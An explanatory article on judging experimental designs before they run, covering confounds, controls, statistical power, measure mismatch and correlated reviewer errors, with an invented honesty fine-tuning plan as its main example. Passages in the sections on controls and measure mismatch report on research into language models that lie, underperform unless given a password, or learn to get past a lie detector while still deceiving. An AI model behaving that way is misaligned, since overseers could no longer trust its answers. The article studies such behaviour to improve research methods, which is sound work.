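# Evaluating experimental designs before they are run

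## What it means to judge an experiment before it is run

An experimental design is the plan of an experiment. The statistician Ronald Fisher set out the principles of experimental design in a 1935 book, and students in most sciences now learn some version of them. Researchers write the plan before they collect any data, so other people can read it while there is still time to change it and ask whether the experiment would answer its question if everything went as planned. Supervisors ask this about their students' designs, funders about applicants' designs, and medicines regulators about drug companies' designs. More recently, developers of AI research systems have begun to ask it too, because those systems now propose many experiments and somebody has to choose which are worth running.

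### The parts of a design

Suppose a grower wants to know whether a new fertiliser raises the yield of tomato plants. The grower has to settle eight things before potting the first seedling.

| Part of the design | The grower's choice |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the fertiliser raise yield in this greenhouse? |
| Conditions | Fertiliser dissolved in water; water alone |
| Units | Single potted plants |
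| Assignment | A shuffled list decides which plant gets which |
| Measures | Weight of ripe fruit per plant after twelve weeks |
| Sample size | 20 plants in each condition |
| Analysis | A comparison of the two average weights, with a margin of error |
| Decision rule | Buy the fertiliser if the gain is at least 10% and chance is an unlikely explanation |

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), a survey of machines that carry out research, gives a similar list and adds the handling of nuisance variables. These are variables such as light and temperature, which affect the yield but are not what the grower is studying. King also emphasises controls, the comparison conditions that rule out other explanations. The plants on plain water are a negative control, which shows what happens without fertiliser. A positive control would be a third group given a fertiliser already known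 to work. If that group did no better than the plants on water, the fault would lie with the greenhouse or the scales, and the grower would have learned nothing about the new product.

### Soundness, importance, success and ethics

A design is sound if it can answer its stated question, whatever the answer is and however little anyone cares about it. King's example of an unsound design is a fertiliser trial in which the treated plants grow in one type of soil and the untreated plants in another. Soil is then a confound, because it varies with the fertiliser and could produce the same difference in yield. The grower could use a thousand plants, weigh the fruit to the milligram and still not know whether the soil or the fertiliser had made the difference.

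Soundness depends on the question as much as on the plan. A grower can use forty pots in one greenhouse to learn how the product performs there, but the same plan would be unsound if a ministry wanted to know whether farmers in a drier region should buy it. A reviewer who notices this can ask for a bigger experiment or a narrower claim.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether language models can turn down flawed machine-learning proposals, defines the term in much the same way. The judge must decide whether the planned experiments can test the hypothesis and support the intended conclusions, leaving aside novelty, presentation and whether the hypothesis will prove correct. Leaving these aside takes some discipline, because a reviewer encounters them in the same few pages as the experimental plan.

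In medicine, some experiments are clearly sound but not very important. *Better prioritization to increase research value and decrease waste* gives the example of rheumatology, where 80% of the trials on a large public registry are comparisons with a placebo, while patients and doctors want to know which of the available drugs works best. A placebo trial can be a sound test of whether a drug has any effect, but it doesn't help a patient choose between two drugs that both work. Some evaluators therefore judge soundness and importance separately. *ScholarEval* (2025), an AI tool that compares research plans with the published literature, produces one review of soundness and another of contribution.

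Whether an idea will work is a separate question from whether the experiment will give informative evidence. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six language models propose small machine-learning experiments, each with a threshold that a specified measurement had to pass. Other models then ran the experiments, judged whether each was sound and interpreted the evidence. Half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis, while a fifth of the sound ones that passed were inconclusive. In one case, four proposals tested the same idea, and the reviewing models judged that all four results supported it. Three of the proposals had required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed; the fourth had required 8 and failed.

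Kanke's test of soundness requires only that an experiment be valid and follow its written plan. Experiments by GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, passed this test as often as those by GPT-6.1 Sol, but they gave informative evidence only 38% of the time, compared with 74% for Sol's. So a plan can be valid at every step and still leave its question unanswered, and a judge who checks only the steps will approve it. Language models that had seen the results assigned all these labels, so the pattern is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

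Ethics is also a separate judgement, and drug regulation treats it as one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can impose a clinical hold, an order that delays or suspends a trial of an experimental drug. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* list the grounds for a hold. For Phase 1 trials, usually the first and smallest in people, the grounds mostly concern danger to participants, unqualified investigators, and missing or misleading information. For Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials, which test whether the drug works, the FDA can also impose a hold if the plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". This additional ground concerns soundness, and the word "clearly" sets a high bar for the agency to step in.

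The scientific and ethical judgements of an experiment overlap. A trial that cannot answer its question exposes people to risk without producing knowledge that could justify it, so an ethics board has a reason to look at the design. But a trial that withheld a life-saving treatment from half its patients might be an excellent test of that treatment, and no board should allow it.

### Who makes the judgement

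The people and institutions that judge a design have different powers over it. A funder compares proposals for a limited budget, so it must weigh importance and soundness in one decision. Ethics boards can refuse a study that puts its participants at undue risk. Before any data exist, some journals review the plan and commit to publishing the article. Researchers also judge their own designs, often by trying them on a few people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes how survey researchers interview participants about what they took a question to mean, and revise the study before running it at scale. The same paper names William Shadish and colleagues' typology of threats to validity as the standard reference for reasoning about imperfect designs.

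AI research agents, language models that plan and carry out research with little supervision, can propose and run experiments cheaply. In Kanke's study, an agent working alone proposed five experiments and a second agent implemented them, for an average total of $15.31. At that price, $1,000 pays for about 325 experiments, and a person who spent half an hour on each plan would need four working weeks to read them all. King thinks many machine-generated hypotheses are worthless, so selecting them matters as much as generating them. So far, people at the leading AI laboratories still seem to do the selecting. Kanke cites a May 2026 risk assessment by the evaluation group METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. Ho and colleagues call the missing step a "first gate", a judgement that stops a flawed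 design before anyone uses computing time on it.

### Checking and producing

Such a gate would take little effort if judging a design were easier than producing one, and in many kinds of work checking is easier. Wei's essay on which tasks AI can learn, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives Sudoku as a prime example. A solver may have to try many candidates and undo some of them, but a person checking a full grid only has to confirm that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9 once and that the printed clues are unchanged. The check takes no skill at Sudoku and shows conclusively whether the solution is right or wrong. Whether a computer that can quickly check an answer can also quickly find one is a general version of this question, which computer scientists call P versus NP. Most of them believe that for some problems it cannot. Basu and Sabin (2026), in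 *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, described the question as still open in late November 2026.

Sudoku is easy to check because its rules are complete and everything they refer to is on the page. An experimental design is harder to check because whether it works depends on facts that the plan may not mention. For the grower's plan, these include whether one end of the greenhouse is warmer, whether the seedlings came from two different nurseries, and whether fruit weight at twelve weeks tracks the yield of a whole season. King points out that the controls an experiment needs depend on what causes what in that experiment, which nobody can work out from the statistical form of the data alone. The reviewer has to list the rival explanations from memory and experience, and cannot know when the list is complete.

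Running the experiment does not show whether its design was sound either. The trial with two soils could produce a large, clean difference in yield, just as a sound trial could. Anyone who wants to score reviewers therefore has to compare their judgments with other people's opinions. Ho and colleagues used the soundness scores that peer reviewers had given to papers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They kept only papers on which the reviewers roughly agreed, dropped those with middling scores, and ended with 1,099 proposals out of some 35,000 submissions. Since the peer reviewers had read whole papers with results, twelve researchers then judged 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The resulting benchmark is a careful record of expert opinion, including any mistakes the experts share.

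### The cost of a wrong verdict

A judge can pass a flawed design, which is a false approval, or turn down a sound one, which is a false rejection.

The most obvious result of a false approval is a useless run, which wastes money and the other things King counts, such as equipment time and scarce samples. *The Role of Open Access in Reducing Waste in Medical Research* (Glasziou, 2014) quotes the statistician Doug Altman's complaint, made twenty years earlier, about the "huge sums of money" going into medical research that was seriously flawed, partly because of inappropriate designs and small samples. *Laying the groundwork and designing for trust*, an article on research protocols, argues that good planning could prevent or at least reduce most problems of this kind.

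It is harder to say how much of the waste comes from design. In an often-repeated estimate from 2009, Iain Chalmers and Paul Glasziou put the potentially wasted share of health research at 85%. But *Patient and public involvement in reducing health and care research waste* traces the loss chiefly to unpublished studies, reports too unclear to use and new studies that ignored earlier ones. A design reviewer could have caught the neglect of earlier studies but very little of the rest. *Characterization changes and research waste in randomized controlled trials* finds avoidable design flaws in 36 of 74 published trials of weight-loss surgery (48.6%). That count includes trials whose risk of bias was unclear, so some may have been well designed but badly described.

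A misleading result that people believe does more harm than a useless run, which wastes only the money spent on it. People act on the misleading result and plan further experiments around it. The grower with two soils, for example, would buy the fertiliser every spring.

False rejections are harder to see, because a sound study that never takes place produces no data to show that the reviewer was wrong. Institutions that answer publicly for bad studies, but never for sound ones they blocked, have a reason to lean towards refusal. Refusing every proposal even looks rigorous, because it prevents all false approvals. When Ho and colleagues told models to reject any proposal that was not clearly strong, GPT-5.4 rejected all 1,099, which made it useless as a judge.

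Where to set the bar depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the reviewer's probability that a design is sound, *A* the cost of a false approval and *R* the cost of a false rejection. Approving the design has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *pR*. Approval is the better choice when (1 − *p*)*A* is smaller than *pR*, which comes to

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

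If a false approval is nine times as bad as a false rejection, as it might be for a large trial of a risky drug, the reviewer should be more than 90% sure before approving. If a false rejection is nine times as bad, as it may be for a three-dollar experiment on a promising idea, 10% is enough. A reviewer rarely has good numbers for this calculation, because *R* is the value of knowledge that nobody has yet and *p* is the judgement the reviewer is trying to make.

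Better tools might improve *p* or make it easier to obtain. Wei observes that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand, as when an examiner writes an answer key or a programmer writes test cases. Organised peer review, checklists, statistical calculation and AI critics are attempts to do something similar for experimental designs. The question is whether any of them makes a design easier to judge than to produce, so that someone without the expertise to plan the experiment can still tell whether it is sound.

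*Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (2025) reprints the instructions for the experimental-design expert in MARG, a system of AI agents that review scientific papers. The instructions recommend that the agent consider how it would have conducted the experiments and compare that with what the researchers did. A reviewer who follows this advice has to design the experiment as well, which suggests that judging a design takes as much expertise as producing one.

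## Four common flaws and how they show in a plan

How much expertise a reviewer needs depends on the flaw, and one short plan is enough to show how widely this varies. Suppose a team wants to show that fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, can make a language model less deceptive. The team submits this plan:

> We will fine-tune a language model on the 5,000 honesty dialogues that our classifier picked as the most honest from a larger collection. The fine-tuned model and the original will each answer 20 separate test prompts that give the model a reason to deceive the user. The same classifier will mark each answer as honest or deceptive. If the fine-tuned model deceives less often than the original, we will conclude that training on honesty dialogues makes language models deceive less.

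A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, here honest and deceptive. The plan is invented and has four flaws: a confound, weak controls, low power and a measure mismatch. Several groups have published real experiments on the same question, and their results show which of these flaws matter in practice.

### Confound

The confound here is extra training, which, like the soil in the fertiliser trial, varies together with the factor under test, the honest content of the dialogues. The fine-tuned model has had both, and the original has had neither. The flaw shows in the words "compare the fine-tuned model with the original".

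A reviewer has to know that extra training on almost any text may change how a model answers in order to notice it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to suppress politically sensitive facts, such as what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Fine-tuning on general honesty data made the models more truthful about these topics. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary set of chat examples not designed to teach honesty, also helped, though less. A team that tested only the honesty-trained model and the original would have credited honesty data with the whole gain.

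The choice of comparison can also change the measured size of an effect. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), a training set in which 1% of the examples were harmful lowered one model's honesty by 25% compared with the untouched model, but by more than 30% compared with a model given control training without harmful examples. So the control training must have raised honesty by itself.

Every experiment has some conceivable confound, so a reviewer has to decide which ones deserve an objection. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, suggest asking how the problem would arise in this study, whether it is plausible or merely possible, and whether it pushes the result in the same direction as the claimed effect. Their example is a study of WIC, a US programme meant to improve pregnancy outcomes among low-income women. The study compares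 eligible women with ineligible women. Food stamps are a plausible confound because the two programmes have similar eligibility rules, so women eligible for WIC may also receive food stamps. Better nutrition from food stamps could also improve pregnancies, so it could account for some or all of the apparent benefit of WIC. A reviewer would need to know about food stamps to notice this problem.

The honesty plan does badly on the same questions. Extra training is built into the comparison, and the Alpaca result makes it plausible that this training affects the answers. It can also push them towards honesty, the direction the team hopes to see.

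The team can repair the plan by fine-tuning a third model on the same number of neutral dialogues, about cooking or travel for example, and basing its conclusion on the difference between the two fine-tuned models. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) used a similar control. The best honesty training in the paper raised the average honesty rate across five test settings from 27% to 52%. Three of those settings used models that had been trained to lie, and any further training might have made them forget the habit. So the researchers also fine-tuned models on computer code, instruction-following examples and web text. The honesty data clearly had a larger effect, so forgetting is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

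### Weak controls

The confound is the rival explanation, and the missing neutral arm (one of the groups in a comparison) is the negative control that would test it. A missing control is not mentioned in the plan, so the reviewer has to notice that there are only two models and work out which others the conclusion needs.

The honesty plan compares the trained model with the original, which controls only for what the model was like before training. A hurried reviewer might stop at two flaws and miss this one, because the plan does contain a comparison. Campbell and Stanley, in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), considered a study without any comparison to be of almost no scientific value, and the plan does meet that minimum requirement.

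Adding a neutral arm to the plan isn't enough either, because the neutral dialogues could differ from the honesty dialogues in other ways. When Casademunt and colleagues kept the Alpaca questions but had DeepSeek, a Chinese model, write new answers, the honesty gain seen with the original answers disappeared. Scores ended up near or below those of the untouched model, depending on the analysis. One possible reason, they suggest, is that the original answers had carried non-Chinese values into the models. So whether a team concluded that ordinary fine-tuning makes this kind of model more truthful would depend on which set of answers it used in its neutral arm. A sensible fix is to have one model write both sets of dialogues, at similar lengths, and to use more than one neutral set if money allows. The expense is modest, since Casademunt and colleagues ran most of their training on a single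 graphics processor.

The plan also lacks a positive control, a model known to deceive. If both models score 20 out of 20 for honesty, perhaps neither deceives, or perhaps the prompts are too gentle to tempt a model into lying, or the classifier misses lies. Such a control would show whether the test can detect deception, because a working test should give it a bad score. In one of their settings, Wang and colleagues ensured that Claude Sonnet 3.7's honesty rate started at zero by keeping only multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly when the user seemed innocent and incorrectly when the user seemed to intend harm.

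A positive control can fail too. Researchers often make a deceptive model by training it to state falsehoods, but a model that has learned to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. Training may instead have changed its belief or taught it to produce the sentence by reflex. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that existing models of this kind often do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier successes and failures at detecting lies hard to interpret. Evidence of a contrary belief was limited for most of the seven model families they surveyed, because the creators had checked only that the behaviour appeared.

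Wang and colleagues had the same problem with a model that they had trained to do worse at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the model rejected its own wrong solutions 77% of the time, which suggests that it could recognize them as wrong, but it also rejected 40% of its correct ones. A reviewer who knows this literature will ask the team for evidence that its deceptive model can distinguish true answers from false ones, while other reviewers will probably be satisfied that the plan includes a positive control.

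### Low power

Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Judging whether "20 separate test prompts" gives enough power requires some idea of how large the effect might be.

Published results give a rough idea of how large an effect to expect. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), honesty-directed fine-tuning lowered the rate of lying by 11 percentage points in one set-up, with a margin of error from 3 to 18. In another set-up the rate fell by 2 points, with a margin of error from a fall of 11 to a rise of 6. With 20 prompts, each answer is worth 5 points, so an 11-point improvement is about two answers. Two identical models that each lied half the time would differ by at least two answers in about 64% of such experiments. They would differ by at least five answers, which matches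 the average gain that Wang and colleagues measured, in about 15%.

A modest but real improvement will therefore most likely produce an unclear result, which the team might report as evidence that honesty training doesn't work. Shadish and colleagues consider low power a major cause of such false negatives, and cite a 1989 review that found very low power in most studies comparing two psychotherapies. They recommend reporting the size of an effect with a margin of error, so that readers can distinguish a small effect from one the experiment could not measure.

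The obvious fix is to use more prompts, and the team can calculate how many with standard formulas once it has decided what size of effect it wants to detect. Giving both models the same prompts also makes each prompt more informative, because with separate sets, some of the difference in scores comes from one set being harder than the other. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of how confident models are when they mislead, used 100 scenarios that were absent from the training data and compared the original and fine-tuned models on each one.

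That study also repeated the fine-tuning three times. Training involves chance, so two runs of the same recipe can produce different models. Testing one fine-tuned model on a thousand prompts would measure that model precisely, but it wouldn't show how much the results vary between runs, and the team's conclusion is about a training method. In *Confidently Deceptive* the three models behaved almost identically, which was reassuring. The honesty plan has only one training run, a flaw that a reviewer who looks only at the number of prompts will miss.

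### Measure mismatch

A measure mismatch occurs when a measure does not capture what the claim is about, even if the researchers compute it correctly. The team's claim is about deception, but its measure is a classifier's output. The sign of this in the plan is the phrase "the same classifier".

Suppose the classifier tends to rate text as honest when it contains phrases such as "to be completely transparent". If the team uses it to pick the training dialogues, it will favor dialogues with those phrases, and the model will learn them along with whatever honesty the dialogues contain. During the test, the model writes "To be completely transparent, I found no problems with the product" while concealing a problem, and the classifier marks the answer as honest. The measured deception rate falls, but the user is no better informed. A neutral arm would not reveal this flaw, because the neutral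 dialogues did not teach the phrases, so the honesty-trained model would still score better.

To see the danger of scoring a model with the same classifier that influenced its training data, a reviewer has to know that classifiers react to wording and that fine-tuned models pick up the style of their training examples. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) let a lie detector influence the training labels but used a separate judge to score the results, because a model can learn to get past the detector while still deceiving.

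A separate classifier helps only if it measures the right thing. According to Scale AI, many supposed tests of honesty actually measure accuracy, meaning whether a model's beliefs are correct. They don't show whether the model says what it believes. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), most leading models of the time did well on tests of truthfulness but showed a substantial tendency to lie under pressure. Researchers can also measure deception itself in several ways. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared five measures with human ratings of the same dialogues and found correlations from 0.58 to 0.79. The correlation for a simple count of falsehoods was 0.61.

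"Deceive less" could mean that the model lies less often or that it misleads fewer people. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* treats these separately, which matters because one kind of training made the model's lies more successful without clearly changing how often it lied. The team's classifier only counts deceptive answers, so it would have missed this harm.

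The classic case of measure mismatch is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with a hoof. According to Shadish and colleagues, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst concluded that the horse was responding to subtle signs from people who expected it to start or stop. Observers had counted the taps correctly, but the taps measured how well Hans read people rather than his arithmetic. The remedy is to use a questioner who doesn't know the answer and so cannot give it away.

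The honesty plan similarly needs a judge that had no part in choosing the training dialogues. The team should also give the judge the facts. Wang and colleagues gave theirs the information the tested model was hiding, such as the decoded text of a secret instruction, so that it could compare the answer with the truth instead of going by tone. People should also label a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Replacing the judge with an existing lie detector would be riskier. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found that detectors trained on one kind of lie did barely better on unfamiliar kinds than models simply told to look for lies.

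### The longer list of threats to validity

Researchers call such flaws threats to validity, meaning specific reasons why a conclusion from an experiment could be wrong. Campbell and Stanley listed 12. Eight concern internal validity (whether the treatment made a difference in this particular experiment), and four concern external validity (whether the result holds elsewhere). The Incidental Economist's *Methods* traces the growth of the list from those 12, first published in 1957, to 33 in 1979 and 37 in 2002. The 2002 version, by Shadish and colleagues, sorts threats under four kinds of validity.

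| Kind of validity | What it asks about the honesty plan | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical conclusion | Do training and deception vary together, and how strongly? | 20 prompts are too few to tell |
| Internal | Did the training cause the difference? | One model may get easier prompts |
| Construct | Are "honesty training" and "deception" the right names for what the team did and measured? | The effect may come from any fine-tuning, and the classifier may measure style |
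| External | Would the result hold for other models and prompts? | The team tests only one model |

The confound in the honesty plan is a threat to construct validity, although textbooks usually present confounding as a threat to internal validity. Food stamps threaten internal validity in the WIC study because they might have produced the benefit without WIC. In the honesty plan, the team's training may well have caused the change, but its honest content may have had nothing to do with it, so the treatment may be mislabeled. Laerd Dissertation, a methods guide for students, lists "construct confounding" among the threats to construct validity, along with "mono-method bias", the risk of relying on a single method of measurement.

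Missing controls have no row of their own because they leave threats untested rather than being threats themselves. Without a deceptive model as a control, for example, the team cannot rule out that its prompts are so easy that every model scores near the top, which would hide any improvement.

The list reveals two problems beyond the original four. The plan does not specify how the team will divide the prompts between the models, and if the harder ones went to the original, the fine-tuned model would look more honest than it is. The conclusion also refers to "language models" in general, although the team tests only one. Casademunt and colleagues found that the benefit of honesty training differed considerably between two models from the same family, so the team should either test more models or narrow its claim.

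Lists like this help a reviewer who already knows the field more than one who doesn't. "Construct confounding" is a useful prompt for someone who can think of ways fine-tuning changes a model, but it contains no information about fine-tuning. Shadish and colleagues accept that ruling out threats depends on background knowledge of the topic, and that most researchers rely on fallible judgement when there is no agreed theory of what is plausible. Many of the original threats came from criticisms of past experiments, so the list partly records mistakes that people had already noticed.

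### Which flaws an outsider can see

Imagine a statistician who has never worked with language models reading the honesty plan.

Low power is the easiest of the four flaws to spot. The plan gives the sample size, and if the team also stated the effect it hoped to detect, the statistician could work out the power without knowing what fine-tuning is. Knowledge of the field still helps in choosing a realistic effect and recognising that a single training run is also a small sample.

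The second flaw is weak controls. Experimenters in many sciences routinely ask for negative and positive controls, and the statistician can see that the plan has only two arms. But choosing dialogues that are actually neutral, or a model that is actually lying, requires much more knowledge of the subject.

The confound is harder to see. A statistician used to drug trials might think of the placebo effect and wonder whether any training would have the same effect. That would be a good guess, but without knowing the Alpaca result, the statistician could not tell whether it was plausible enough to justify adding another arm.

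The measure mismatch is probably the hardest flaw to spot, even though the plan states its cause. Using the same classifier throughout may look like good practice to an outsider, since scientists normally avoid changing instruments mid-experiment. If the team had left out how it selected the dialogues, even an expert would have had to ask to find the problem.

This ranking is a judgement about one plan, and different wording could change it. But it suggests a risk when reviewers comment only on what they can check from the page. They would tell the team to use more prompts, and the team would raise the number from 20 to 2,000 and could end up measuring very precisely how highly the classifier scores the style it selected.

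## Why finding a flaw is easier than certifying a design

A reviewer can refute a design by finding one flaw serious enough to defeat its purpose, but can certify it only by ruling out every such flaw. A reviewer who tells the honesty team only that 20 prompts are too few has missed the plan's other three flaws, but is still right that it needs changing. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong has missed all four, and the team may take this as permission to go ahead.

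People can sometimes prove that something does not exist. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) deals with claims that a circuit is the smallest one that can do a certain job. A program finds the circuit and writes a proof that no circuit one size smaller can do the job. A second, independently written program then checks the proof. All 111 proofs passed. The method works because the problem defines exactly what counts as a circuit, so the proof has a definite set of candidates to rule out. Nobody has defined exactly what can go wrong with an experiment, so the same method cannot prove that a design has no flaws.

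### An unfinished list

In 1979 the epidemiologist David Sackett listed 56 biases that can distort research. Aronson's *When I use a word... Lists of biases and a catalogue* (2025) reports that his list and later ones together contain about 150, and that a group at Oxford has written up 67 in an online catalogue. The group's working list has more than 100, according to Catalogue of Bias' *From Professor David Sackett to today*. *Meta-research*, an essay on the study of research itself, puts the number in biomedicine alone at 235.

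Some of this growth probably comes from people dividing old categories more finely, and most entries are irrelevant to any given design. But a reviewer who checked a design against all 235 would still have no reason to rule out a 236th that applied.

Some flaws are unknown to the whole field when a reviewer reads the plan. For instance, Cooney, Africa and Irving showed that models trained to state falsehoods may not be lying. Before then, someone reviewing a plan to test lie detectors on such models would have had to guess at the problem. Other design choices may be impossible to settle without running both versions, as Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Tampered ML*, a study that planted flaws in designs taken from machine-learning papers.

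### Which objections are decisive

A flaw shows that a design is bad only if the flaw is serious, and a reviewer can say of almost any experiment that the sample may be unrepresentative or the measure imperfect. The biostatistician Irwin Bross complained about this kind of "hit-and-run" criticism in 1960, when the link between smoking and lung cancer was still in dispute. Bross wanted critics to show that their rival explanation was tenable. That takes knowledge of the subject, so under Bross's standard, refuting a design loses much of its apparent advantage over certifying one.

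Gelman (2017), in *Learning from and responding to statistical criticism*, is more sympathetic to objections that take little effort to make, because even a mistaken criticism can reveal a problem that the researcher can fix. Before publication, a referee may raise a concern without showing that it changes anything, and the author has to correct the problem or explain why it is unimportant. After publication, the critic has to show that the problem matters. Gelman doubts that either arrangement is right. An easy objection to a plan does little harm if the fix is also easy. The honesty team could add a neutral arm with one more training run, but a hospital told to double the size of a trial because of a vague worry may have to abandon it.

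A reviewer can show conclusively that an objection is decisive if a rival explanation would produce the same data. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) contains a proof of this for experiments on how neural networks compute. Take any rule for announcing that a claim is established, and suppose the rule announces false claims at most 5% of the time. If a rival mechanism would give the same data in every available experiment, the rule will announce a true claim at most 5% of the time too, however many trials the researchers run. If the rival would give slightly different data, more trials do help. A rule that is certain to announce the true claim eventually then needs, on average, at least

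log(1/α) / D\*

trials, where α is the permitted error rate and D\* measures how far the data would differ. With α at 5% and D\* at 0.01, that comes to about 300. As D\* shrinks towards zero the number grows without limit, which is why the grower with two soils gained nothing from a thousand plants.

Few objections are that clear-cut, partly because a flaw's severity depends on the question. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 4*, describes a trial of yoga as a treatment for distress in which inflexible people are less likely to keep up the exercises. A health service that wants to know whether offering yoga helps can compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not, because dropout is part of the effect it wants to measure. But dropout is a serious flaw for a physiologist who wants to know what doing yoga achieves, because the people who persisted were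 more flexible to begin with.

Experts disagree about how serious a flaw is even when they agree about the facts. When graduate-trained validators rejected one of Ebadian and colleagues' planted flaws, they usually accepted that the method had changed but not that it was clearly worse. Comparing two designs avoids some of this difficulty, since one important difference is enough to decide between them. The language models in that study were more accurate at choosing between designs than at scoring each alone.

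### What a clean review is worth

A design with a clean review has survived an attempt to refute it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2006) argues that survival counts as support only if the scrutiny was severe, so anyone who relies on it needs a way to tell severe tests from lenient ones. The severity of a review depends on how often the reviewer would have objected if the design had been flawed.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 designs are sound, and that a reviewer flags 60% of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. These figures are only for illustration. The reviewer passes 27 of the 30 sound designs and 28 of the 70 flawed ones. The probability that a design with a clean review is sound is therefore

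27 / (27 + 28) ≈ 49%.

So a clean review raises the probability that a design is sound from 30% to about 50%. A flag is much more informative. The reviewer flags 42 flawed designs and 3 sound ones, so a flagged design has a 7% chance of being sound. A clean review multiplies the odds of soundness by 2.25, while a flag divides them by 6.

Reducing false alarms would hardly help. If the reviewer never flagged a sound design, a clean review would raise the probability that the design is sound to only 52%. Catching 90% of flawed designs instead of 60% would raise it to 79%.

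A second clean review raises the probability from 49% to about 68%, provided that the reviewers are independent, meaning that the second is as likely to catch a flaw the first missed as any other flaw. This is a strong assumption, because flaws that one reviewer misses tend to be hard to notice. Suppose instead that 21 of the 70 flawed designs have a flaw that no available reviewer can see. Each reviewer still catches 60% of the flawed designs, by catching 42 of the other 49, but two reviewers together now miss 22 flawed designs instead of about 11.

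| Clean reviews | Probability of soundness, independent reviewers | Probability of soundness, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 68% | 52% |
| 3 | 83% | 51% |

When reviewers share a blind spot, the third clean review slightly lowers the probability that a design is sound. By then, nearly all the remaining flawed designs have the flaw reviewers can't see, so they pass every time, while each new reviewer wrongly flags a tenth of the sound designs. Even if reviewers never raised a false alarm, the probability could not exceed 59%, because 21 flawed designs would always pass along with the 30 sound ones.

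Shared blind spots are a particular concern with language models, which are cheap enough to run in large panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and scored them against the majority answer of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent judges would have been expected to fail together on fewer than one. When the nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent votes with the formula

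*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6.

Better models do not necessarily have more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers. Three leading models from different developers were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so by the same formula they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised its value from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the majority vote of the three leading models was the most accurate, so a panel needs more than independence. Neither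 study used experimental designs, where errors could overlap more or less.

Song (2026) tested reviewing more directly in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by a different developer's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by that other model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come as much from using a better reviewer as from using a different one.

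The problem is worse when the reviewer shares the designer's blind spots. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models acting as judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake themselves. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using AI agents in economic theory, gives the example of a flawed lemma that would go undetected because both the model proposing it and the model checking it accept it. Human reviewers trained in the same methods as the designer presumably have this problem too.

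### Ruling out a class of flaws by random assignment

A reviewer can certify a design without listing every possible flaw if how the experiment is built rules out a whole class of flaws at once. Random assignment, for example, rules out confounding between the treatment and any characteristic the units had beforehand.

Each of the grower's tomato plants has two possible yields, one with fertiliser and one without, and the grower will only ever see one of them. As Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, explain, the central difficulty of causal inference is to estimate the missing outcome by comparing groups. If the grower picks the plants to treat, healthy-looking ones may get the fertiliser, and the groups would have differed without it. A coin flip does not depend on a plant's health, its nursery or anything else about it. A plant that would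 do well in any case therefore has the same chance of treatment as one that would do badly. In the notation of UC Davis' *Chapter 2*, on randomised experiments, this means that

Pr(A = 1 | Y¹, Y⁰) = Pr(A = 1) = 0.5,

where A = 1 means that the plant gets fertiliser, and Y¹ and Y⁰ are its outcomes with and without it. Each group then shows what would have happened to the other, apart from chance, and the difference between their averages estimates the average effect of the fertiliser. The argument never mentions a particular cause of yield, so it also covers causes that the grower has never heard of.

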